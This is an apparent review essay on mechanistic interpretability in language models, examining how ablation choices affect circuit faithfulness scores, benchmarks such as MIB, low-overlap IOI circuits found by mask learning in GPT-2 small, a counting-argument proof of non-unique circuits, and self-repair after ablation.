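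For the median head or MLP block on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 33 per cent of the loss under mean ablation, 18 per cent of the loss from using a random IOI prompt, and 89 per cent of the loss from using a matched prompt with different names. The optimal constant, like the replacement values in the first three methods, contains no information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under those methods entirely to spoofing. The matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, which presumably limits spoofing, but it can also contain information about the original.

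The choice of ablation changed Li and Janson's assessment of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, because careful mechanistic work should have found the important components. This reasoning depends on the hand-found circuit being approximately right, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

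Optimal ablation also has the practical drawback that each candidate circuit needs its own constants, because the best values depend on which other components are switched off. Mask learning can train the constants along with the switches, but ACDC and EAP would have to refit them for every candidate.

More fundamentally, optimal ablation is the best method only for the question it was designed to answer. The constant it substitutes for a component can still supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the signal to output a name. The 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B would therefore presumably look unimportant under optimal ablation, as they did under mean ablation. A researcher who wants to explain that constant signal needs a different test.

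### Tests of more than average faithfulness

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The independence test checks whether the complement's score is statistically unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each edge of the circuit with that of removing an edge from a randomly added path, which should be useless.

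| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Under the equivalence test, a circuit that falls 1 per cent short of the model on every prompt fails, but one with large errors passes if they are equally often above and below the model. The other failures are easier to interpret. The complement of the IOI circuit still carries task-relevant information, as the circuit's mixed completeness results had already suggested. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still much more faithful than random circuits, even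 those containing 90 per cent of the model's edges.

The choice of ablation affected these tests too. When Shi and colleagues used values from a corrupted prompt, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. A plausible explanation is that replacing everything amounts to running the corrupted prompt, which produces a coherent answer, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

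Averages can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases by pairing every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted ones, a million pairs per task, and measuring the KL divergence between model and circuit on each pair.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
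| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.6 per cent, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean a probability of about one in 2.3 million. Such a circuit can still have a good logit difference, because that metric compares only the two names.

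Many of the worst IOI cases were ordinary sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. One suggested explanation is that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt. It contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" even though the word did not appear in the clean prompt.

That docstring failure looks like spoofing, and the experiment's design made spoofing more likely. The original IOI data pair each prompt with a corrupted version that differs only in the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts freely, so the corrupted one could also have a different object and place. Their test is therefore harder than the one the circuits were built to pass, because the circuit must also contain everything that responds to the object or the place.

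### A common benchmark

A shared benchmark can make scores comparable by fixing these choices for everyone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, supply standard models, tasks and corrupted prompts. They define faithfulness as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. This is the recovery formula from activation patching, with complete ablation as the baseline. If complete ablation exactly reverses the model's logit difference, a circuit with a logit difference of zero scores 0.5, although it recovers 0 per cent by the formula that Wang and colleagues used.

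MIB scores methods instead of individual circuits. A method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges upwards, and two metrics combine their faithfulness, where C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1

Mueller and colleagues introduced two metrics because earlier studies had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher, and so better, when a circuit includes components that help the model give the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, so the best score is zero.

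*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, to which participants submitted eight new methods. The best CMD scores came from a method that discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between resampled datasets. The best CPR scores came from a method that averages the edge scores of three versions of EAP and a form of mask learning. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this combined method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03.

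Those two figures must describe different circuits, because if f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The method must therefore have produced one series of circuits whose preference for the right name is much stronger than the model's, and another whose preference is close to the model's. Which series counts as better depends on the metric.

Researchers disagree about which metric to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) moves CMD to an appendix, on the grounds that it penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative effects. Including those components early lowers f, which moves it further from 1. But CPR rewards leaving those components out, so a researcher cannot rely on it to explain the model's actual behaviour,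 which includes their effects.

The benchmark also favours methods that search with the same ablation it uses for testing, which is to substitute values from corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with corrupted-prompt values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result. It doesn't show that means or optimal constants lead to worse circuits in general, because all three cases were tested with corrupted-prompt values.

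A good CMD does not identify a circuit either. Eight of the methods that Arad and colleagues list scored 0.02 or 0.03 on that task, and CMD does not measure whether they chose the same edges. MIB checks edges directly only in a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. In that model, patching each edge individually ranked the true edges worse than random scores did, although the same method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given this slow method too few examples.

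### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a task is not fully specified until the tester has chosen an ablation. Mueller and colleagues also hold that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces one of the names in an IOI prompt with a random one, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. On this view, two circuits found with different ablations don't necessarily conflict, because they explain different tasks.

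This is convincing when the two ablations remove different information. In X-Proportion, both circuits are correct and differ only in whether finding the position counts as part of the task. The Qwen neurons matter for answering two-option questions in general, but apparently not for recalling a particular capital. Stating the question more precisely resolves both cases.

The other choices are harder to defend as part of the task, and counting them all as part of it would allow any poor score to be explained away. The number of prompts used to compute the mean changes the score, but no researcher wants to know how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects relative to a mean over exactly seven prompts per template. The order of averaging and dividing changes nothing inside the model. When a circuit is defined by its edges, a test that keeps unselected edges doesn't match the claim, and Miller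 and colleagues recommend edge ablation for such circuits.

A more sceptical view is that no ablation method is more correct than the others, so a faithfulness score cannot determine which circuit is right. Li and Janson's results support this view, since the same hand-found circuit looks close to the best of its size under one ablation and far from it under others. Optimal ablation would resolve the question only for people who accept Li and Janson's definition of importance.

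The sceptical view is too strong if it implies that all tests are equally good, because some scores have identifiable defects. For example, resampling would give almost any incomplete circuit a score of 0 per cent on athletes. A circuit that passes under several ablations, each suited to the claim, has better support than one that passes only under the ablation used to find it.

Using the same ablation also doesn't make the circuit unique. Differences in ablation can explain why two studies disagree, but not why Edge Pruning found very different but accurate circuits for IOI when only the random seed changed.

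## Can circuits that share almost no edges do the same task in a language model?

Edge Pruning runs that differed only in random seed found IOI circuits with little in common. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for such circuits deliberately. They challenge what they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that each capability of a language model has a single privileged mechanism, or nearly so. Their main evidence is pairs of subgraphs in GPT-2 small that do the same task but share very few edges.

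### Learning a mask and penalising its reuse

The search builds on DiscoGP, the mask-learning method of *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). DiscoGP looks for a sheaf, a subgraph that does the task with every other edge set to zero. In the version that Chen, Jin and colleagues use, the model's weights stay fixed and training adjusts one number, l_e, for each edge e. At each step the method draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for every edge, U₁ and U₂, and computes

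s_e = σ( [l_e − log(log U₁ / log U₂)] / θ ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is a temperature that controls how sharply s_e moves between 0 and 1. The edge is on if s_e exceeds 0.5 and off otherwise. With this kind of noise, an edge is on with probability σ(l_e): half the time if l_e is 0, and about 95 per cent of the time if l_e is 3. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method updates l_e with the gradient of s_e instead.

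Three losses guide the training. The fidelity loss rewards right answers from the sheaf. The sparsity loss is the expected share of edges that are on:

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all edges e in E

The completeness loss pushes the complement towards equal probabilities for all possible answers, as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains when applying the method to audio models.

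Chen, Jin and colleagues add a fourth loss. If R is the set of edges that earlier runs have already selected, then

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap(R)

The λs are weights. An edge outside R adds λ_s σ(l_e)/|E| to the loss, and an edge in R adds (λ_s + λ_o) σ(l_e)/|E|. Edges in R therefore carry an extra penalty, but training will still keep one that contributes enough to fidelity or completeness.

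### Pairs of sheaves on nine tasks

On IOI, this procedure produced sheaf A, with 1,158 edges (3.56 per cent of the graph), and sheaf B, with 1,289 (3.97 per cent). They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Both give the right name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt.

The team repeated the search on eight more tasks. Seven come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that test grammar, and the first BLiMP row below appears to combine the six after it. The last two columns help interpret the penalised overlap. One gives the overlap, with no penalty, of two sheaves that differ only in random seed, and the other compares nodes instead of edges.

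| Task | Accuracy of A and B | Edge overlap | Edge overlap, no penalty | Node overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 66.9% |
| "Margaret is describing" herself/himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| "Ruth wasn't discussing" herself/themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| "This woman sees these" eyes/eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
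| The same with irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 49.0% |
| The same with an adjective before the noun | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 67.2% |
| The same with both | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 71.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

These edge overlaps are above chance, although Chen, Jin and colleagues describe them as close to it. Two random sets the size of A and B would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,490), an overlap of 1.9 per cent. A and B share twice as many edges, which would almost never happen in a random draw. Two docstring sheaves of average size would overlap by about 1.6 per cent by chance, far less than the actual 11 per cent. The IOI pair is also an extreme case, since the first two sheaves in a separate series of penalised runs overlapped by 12.9 per cent. Still, one such pair is enough to show that two accurate sheaves can have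 very different edges.

The two IOI sheaves use many of the same heads and MLP blocks but connect them differently. The overlap in nodes is partly due to the sheaves' size, since each includes about 70 per cent of the nodes, and two random selections that large would overlap by about 54 per cent. The edges they share are mostly in the early layers.

### What twenty runs have in common

The team then ran the search 20 times for each task, with and without the penalty, in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M. For IOI the results were:

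| Model and search | Edges in all 20 sheaves | Edges in at least one | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, no penalty | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| GPT-2 small, penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |
| Pythia-160M, no penalty | 50 | 11,112 | 2,303 | 80.10% |
| Pythia-160M, penalty | 39 | 11,470 | 2,215 | 79.63% |

The Pythia results follow the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Pythia's IOI sheaves are more than twice as large and get one prompt in five wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. The strongest evidence from Pythia is the "herself/himself" task, where the penalised sheaves averaged 93 per cent accuracy and shared only four edges out of 7,288.

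Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude from these runs that repeated searches do not converge on a common core. But the share of edges common to all runs cannot rise as runs are added, and it does not count the many edges that only some runs share. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would have no edge common to all of them and would together contain about 14,300 distinct edges, almost twice the 7,382 found across the runs in GPT-2 small. In the twentieth penalised run, only 141 of the sheaf's 824 edges were new, whereas more than half would have been new in a random set.

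With everything except the 11 common edges set to zero, the model still answers more than 90 per cent of IOI prompts correctly. All 20 sheaves therefore share a tiny subgraph that can do most of the task, and the other 900 or so edges are needed for at most the last ten percentage points. An overlap score gives all edges equal weight, so differences among unimportant edges can outweigh agreement on the important ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra edges may be noise.

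When the team removed sheaf A from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 edges remained. Removing A therefore also disabled B, unlike in Wang and colleagues' OR gate example, where removing one sub-circuit does no harm because the other still works. B may rely on the 96 edges it shares with A, or removing A may disrupt the remaining activations so badly that B's edges no longer work. Running the 96 shared edges alone, and then B without them, would help to distinguish these explanations.

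Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that, unlike backup heads, which become active only after damage, their sheaves are all present and active when the model runs normally. The edges certainly are, but if A and B were independent routes to the answer, the model should still reach it after losing either one.

### A sheaf with three edges

By searching the subsets of the 11 common edges, the team found a sheaf of only three that gets 86.7 per cent of IOI prompts right. It is a single chain:

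input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output

An attention head's query and key inputs determine which positions it attends to, and its value input determines what information it copies from them. The sheaf supplies only the value input.

Head 10.7 is surprising in this role because Wang and colleagues class it as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. They tested this by taking the model's representation of a name after the first MLP block, passing it through the head's value and output weights, and reversing the sign of the result. The name was then among the top five tokens 98 per cent of the time for the negative name movers, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

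In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) extended this analysis to the whole vocabulary. They computed how attending to each token changes every logit along the path that makes up the three-edge sheaf. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. In the intact model, the head attends to an earlier token if the model is about to predict it again, and lowers that token's logit. On IOI prompts, this lowers the logit of the correct name.

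The sheaf probably gets the right answer because its query and key inputs are zero. Every position then has the same query and key, so the head attends equally to all the tokens it can see and averages what it copies from them. Suppose that the prompt has n tokens, and that each mention of a name lowers that name's logit by a/n, where a is how strongly the head suppresses it. The indirect object (IO) occurs once and the subject (S) twice, so

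logit(IO) − logit(S) ≈ (2a_S − a_IO) / n

The right name gets the higher logit unless the head suppresses it more than twice as strongly as the other name. On this account, the sheaf penalises names in proportion to how often they occur. The formula leaves out the effect of other words on the two logits, and this omission could explain some of the errors.

This account comes from the architecture and the head's weights, and two experiments could test it. The first is to repeat the right name, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". Each name now occurs twice, so the sheaf's preference should mostly disappear. The second is to replace head 10.7 with 9.9, the strongest name mover on the prompts from TransformerLens. Head 9.9 raises the logits of names it attends to, so with equal attention it should favour the wrong name, which occurs twice.

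### What accuracy and zero ablation leave out

If this account is right, the sheaf passes the accuracy test even though it can't complete the sentence. It would lower the logits of both names but lower the correct one less, so "Mary" would beat "John" while both ranked below many unrelated words. The test can't detect this because it compares only the two names.

This is also the most obvious objection to the larger sheaves, but it does not make their scores meaningless. Guessing would not get every prompt right, and *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* reports KL divergences from the full model of only 0.005 to 0.076 for DiscoGP's edge sheaves on three tasks. Low divergence would answer the objection if it were measured over the whole vocabulary, but not if it were measured only over the candidate answers. Chen, Jin and colleagues report accuracy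 for their pairs. Their Edge Pruning runs suggest that a stricter target would reduce the differences but not eliminate them.

A second objection is that zero ablation puts the model in a state far from any that real text produces, since a sheaf of about 1,000 edges leaves some 97 per cent of the graph at zero. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation partly because it gave noisy results. GPT-2 also rescales the input to each component to a standard size, so a term that is one of many in the intact model can dominate once the others are set to zero.

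Chen, Jin and colleagues prefer zero ablation because values from another prompt preserve much of the original information, so a circuit that depends on them may not work on its own. This makes zero ablation a stricter test of whether a circuit is self-sufficient, but not a better test of what the model normally does. In the three-edge sheaf, for example, zeros seem to turn a head that opposes the right answer into one that selects it. Zero ablation cannot fully explain the low overlap, because Edge Pruning found dissimilar circuits without using it.

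### Is any of the three edges indispensable?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even the three-edge sheaf contains no essential component. To test this, they removed its edges from the otherwise intact model and measured accuracy on IOI:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → value input of 10.7 | 99.9% |
| 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| MLP 0 → value input of 10.7, and 10.7 → output | 31.6% |
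| Input → MLP 0, and 10.7 → output | 31.4% |
| Input → MLP 0, and MLP 0 → value input of 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a serial path, where cutting one edge should break the path and cutting a second should add little further damage. In this experiment, cutting any one of the three edges is harmless but cutting any two severely damages performance, as if the model needed any two of the three.

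The fifth row is especially puzzling. Removing the edge from 10.7 to the output leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent, and removing the edge from MLP 0 to the head's value input is also harmless by itself. Yet removing both makes the model choose the wrong name on two-thirds of prompts. Once the output edge is gone, removing the value edge can change only what 10.7 sends to the few components after it, and it is hard to see how that could cause so many errors.

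The loss of 0.1 percentage points in the second row is also unexpected. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP block was the only one whose removal by itself badly damaged performance on IOI. Cutting the block's edge from the input is milder, because the block still receives information through the first layer's heads, but the loss is still remarkably small. Someone should replicate the table before drawing conclusions from it about which edges matter. Even if the results replicate, they apply to the intact model. In the isolated sheaf every edge is essential, because no information about the prompt reaches the output if any one of them is missing.

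The team also barred DiscoGP from using any of the three edges, and it found no IOI sheaf with an accuracy above 80 per cent. Removing the edges from the sheaves DiscoGP had already found cut the average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. But when the team split the prompts by name order, they found sparse sheaves for each half that worked well without the three edges. They conclude that the edges are an indispensable core only if IOI counts as a single task.

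Another possible explanation is that the sheaves for each half solve an easier problem than IOI. If the right name always comes first, or always comes second, a subgraph can choose it by position without detecting that the other name is repeated. Running each sheaf on the other half would settle this, because a sheaf that relied on position would get almost every prompt wrong.

### Disjoint groups of neurons

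Study 2 of *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* uses neither learned masks nor zero ablation. Yavuz took small groups of MLP neurons in three pretrained models and tested every subset of each group. The prompts were questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, the "bridge", to reach the answer, Scar.

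For each question, Yavuz looked for neurons that push the model from the answer towards the bridge when set to their values on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He estimated every neuron's effect with gradients, then measured the top 300 directly. He chose 12 neurons: the six with the strongest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. He patched neurons only at the last token of the prompt. An answer "flips" if the bridge's logit overtakes the answer's.

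A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure them all. He then looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons, where each subset flipped the answer.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, with disjoint flipping subsets | Smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
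| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Groups of 12 random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer, so the choice of group matters. But in 17 of the 28 cases where a chosen group flipped the answer, no single part of the group was necessary.

Disjoint flipping subsets were more common when the model was less sure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the answer's logit led the bridge's by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and the lead varies with the question, so another difference between questions could explain it.

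Simple addition of the neurons' effects would produce the same pattern, even if no neuron duplicated another's function. A scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation in the effects of subsets. Suppose that each of 12 neurons removes a fifth of the lead and the effects add up. Any six of them flip the answer, so the group splits into two halves that each suffice. If the lead were twice as large, each neuron would remove only a tenth of it, a flip would take at least 11 neurons, and any two subsets that flip the answer would overlap.

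The result also means less than a pair of disjoint circuits would, because a flipping subset is enough to change an answer but may not be enough to compute it. Some of the change is disruption, since patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated question also removed most of the lead. Yavuz identified the disjoint pairs from the logits and did not check the model's generated text under each one. He did check the text for four subsets of four neurons on the Lion King question in Qwen. All four produced "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons.

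### Does mask learning find a sheaf or build one?

The most serious objection to the low-overlap sheaves is that training a mask is itself a form of learning. Specifying which 1,000 of the graph's edges stay on takes about 6,400 bits, so a mask could in principle store the answers to thousands of two-way questions. Testing on new prompts would rule out memorisation, but mask training could still have assembled a general solution from parts the model normally uses for something else.

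Masks can do this even in untrained networks. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work that found that some subnetworks of randomly initialised networks had accuracy comparable to that of the trained full network. That accuracy came entirely from choosing which weights to delete. The finding doesn't transfer directly to DiscoGP's edge masks, because deleting individual weights allows far finer control than deleting edges between whole heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has over 100 million weights and only about 32,000 edges.

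A natural control is to run the same search on a randomised model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The proposed procedure applies the method to B randomised networks and calculates

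p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This would be feasible for DiscoGP, which Chen, Jin and colleagues already ran 20 times per task under each condition.

The paper's own experiments illustrate how much the comparison can matter. They test probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on randomly reinitialised copies of BERT at any layer. In another experiment, the team randomised the transformer blocks of Pythia-160M but kept its embeddings, the learned vectors for each token. A probe at the last layer could still partly recover the locations of named places, because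 the embeddings already contained that information.

For the IOI sheaves, the equivalent control would keep GPT-2's embeddings, randomise its blocks, and train masks with the same losses and a similar number of edges. If those masks also reached nearly 100 per cent on new prompts, a sheaf's accuracy would be almost no evidence of what GPT-2 has learned. But failure on the randomised model would not fully validate the method, because the three-edge sheaf relies on a head that learned to suppress names, and the mask seems to put that ability to a new use.

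Reversing the answers while keeping the trained model would test whether the sheaves reflect something in the model. On IOI, GPT-2 small prefers the correct name to the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. DiscoGP could use the same losses to train masks that choose the repeated name, then test them on new prompts. If it found equally sparse and accurate sheaves for this behaviour, which the model almost never shows, then a sheaf's success would not be evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the task. If it failed but still found many different sheaves for the correct answer, there would be a much stronger case that those sheaves reflect something in the model.

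## Why would a language model contain so many adequate circuits?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue mathematically that a large model has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must affect the output in nearly the same way, which would explain their low-overlap pairs. They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis and offer a proof. Other explanations draw on properties of trained models: later components compensate for damage, several components write the same answer, or many settings of the weights compute the same function. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, may encourage some of these properties.

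### The counting argument

The proof begins by treating the model as linear. Each edge e gets a vector s_e that lists its effect on the outputs for every prompt in a test set. With N prompts and m outputs per prompt, the vector has D = N × m coordinates. On IOI, the only output that matters for accuracy is the difference between the two names' logits, so one coordinate per prompt is enough. The proof assumes that these effects add up, so the effect of a circuit C is

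S(C) = Σ s_e, summed over the edges e in C.

Next, the proof divides the space of possible effects into cells. Suppose every circuit has s edges and no edge changes any coordinate by more than B. Each coordinate of S(C) then lies between −sB and sB. Rounding it to the nearest multiple of δ leaves about 2sB/δ + 1 possible values, so the number of cells is at most

K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D.

If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell (the pigeonhole principle), and their effects differ by at most δ in every coordinate. For example, ten edges give 252 circuits of five edges each. If B is 1 and δ is 0.1, there are 101 cells on one prompt, so some circuits must share a cell. On two prompts there are 10,201 cells, so each circuit could have its own.

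Two circuits in the same cell might differ by only one edge. To guarantee a pair with low overlap, the proof uses V, the number of circuits whose overlap with a given circuit exceeds a limit τ. If cells contain more than 1 + V circuits on average, some cell must contain two circuits whose overlap is at most τ.

The last step is to show that similar logits give identical answers. If the top token leads by a margin γ and every logit changes by less than γ/2, the top token stays the same. With a lead of 3, for example, each logit can change by anything less than 1.5. The margin has to hold on every prompt, so the prompt with the smallest lead sets the tolerance for all of them.

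### How many prompts does the guarantee cover?

A model with 32,500 edges, roughly the number in GPT-2 small, has about 10^1938 circuits of 1,000 edges. Suppose a single edge can change the logit difference by up to five times δ, so that each coordinate has 10,000 cells. Each extra prompt multiplies the number of cells by 10,000, so the cells soon outnumber the circuits.

| Pair required | Most prompts for which counting guarantees one |
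|---|---|
| Any two different circuits | 484 |
| Overlap of at most 10% | 21 |
| Overlap of at most 4.1%, as in the IOI pair | 3 |

If the circuits had to agree on the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the guarantee would not cover even one prompt.

The proof uses a much smaller graph than the experiments, with one edge for each head and each MLP block. That edge carries the component's output into the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 of these edges, which give at most about 6 × 10^45 circuits of any one size, so with the same cells a collision is certain only up to 11 coordinates. Choosing among these edges is also the same as choosing among nodes, but the two IOI sheaves share most of their nodes.

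These limits apply only to what counting can guarantee. IOI prompts resemble one another, so an edge that helps on one probably helps on many. If ten numbers determined an edge's effects on every IOI prompt, a similar argument could cover any number of prompts, but that argument would require evidence that so few numbers are enough.

### Do the colliding circuits match the model?

Two circuits that collide agree with each other, but they may not agree with the full model. For example, if the full model's logit difference is +3.5 on every prompt and two circuits both give −2, the circuits share a cell even though both always choose the wrong name.

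In the proof, the claim that each of the two circuits stays close to the full model comes from an assumption rather than from the collision. The assumption is that the logits of any pruned version of the model lie within δ of the full model's. Read literally, this includes a version with no edges left. Any two circuits would then preserve accuracy, and the counting argument would be unnecessary.

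The formula for a circuit's logits has a related fault. It adds the effects of the circuit's edges to the full model's logits, which already include them. An empty circuit would therefore behave like the full model. The formula should instead subtract the effects of the deleted edges. The collision argument still holds after this correction, because the total effect of all edges is fixed. But the corrected formula shows that the argument also requires the effects of the deleted edges to add up to almost nothing on every prompt.

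Counting cannot establish non-uniqueness because it doesn't show which cells are crowded. The crowded ones probably contain poor circuits. If the effects of all 32,500 edges add up to a logit difference of 3.55, then 1,000 edges chosen at random contribute 0.11 on average. A proof of non-uniqueness would have to start with a circuit that works and show that a very different circuit shares its cell.

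### What the linear model leaves out

A linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, but isolating a circuit of 1,000 edges means deleting 97 per cent of the graph. EAP's linear estimates can be poor even for single edges. The linear model also ignores how edges depend on one another. It gives an edge into a head the same value whether or not the head's output edges remain, although the edge is useless without them.

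Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, on IOI, ablating the three name movers together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The linear model cannot represent an OR gate, because it predicts that removing both inputs is as harmless as removing one. The theory therefore leaves out the simplest known source of alternative circuits.

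The remaining part of the theorem is that if two circuits with few common edges both stay within half the margin of the full model, both give its answers. This is true, but it doesn't establish that such circuits exist in a trained model, which is the question at issue. The pairs that Chen, Jin and colleagues found by searching are better evidence for their hypothesis than the proof is.

### Repair after damage

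The eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues found suggest a different explanation, that some components serve as backups for others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for such behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit when everything after the layer stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets later layers adjust.

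In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. After the team ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70 per cent of the loss caused by ablation.

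Not all of these responses indicate redundancy. A true reserve contributes nothing while the first component works and takes over when it fails. The late MLP blocks act more like a brake on the first component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. An experimenter would measure a repair of 0.7x even though no component has taken over the first one's role.

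Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on a million tokens of general text. Repair was common but erratic, ranging from almost none to more than the original loss. Part of it came from the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a scale factor S. If ablation changes this factor to S′, the answer's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because dividing by a smaller number has scaled up everything else. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. Measured self-repair is therefore not a measure of spare components.

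### Reserve or standing coupling?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly the release of a brake. Instead of removing a component, they varied the strength λ of its signal. They did this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. At λ = 1 the component behaves normally, at 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution E of later neurons and similar small units. A reserve that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

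E(λ) = own + γλ

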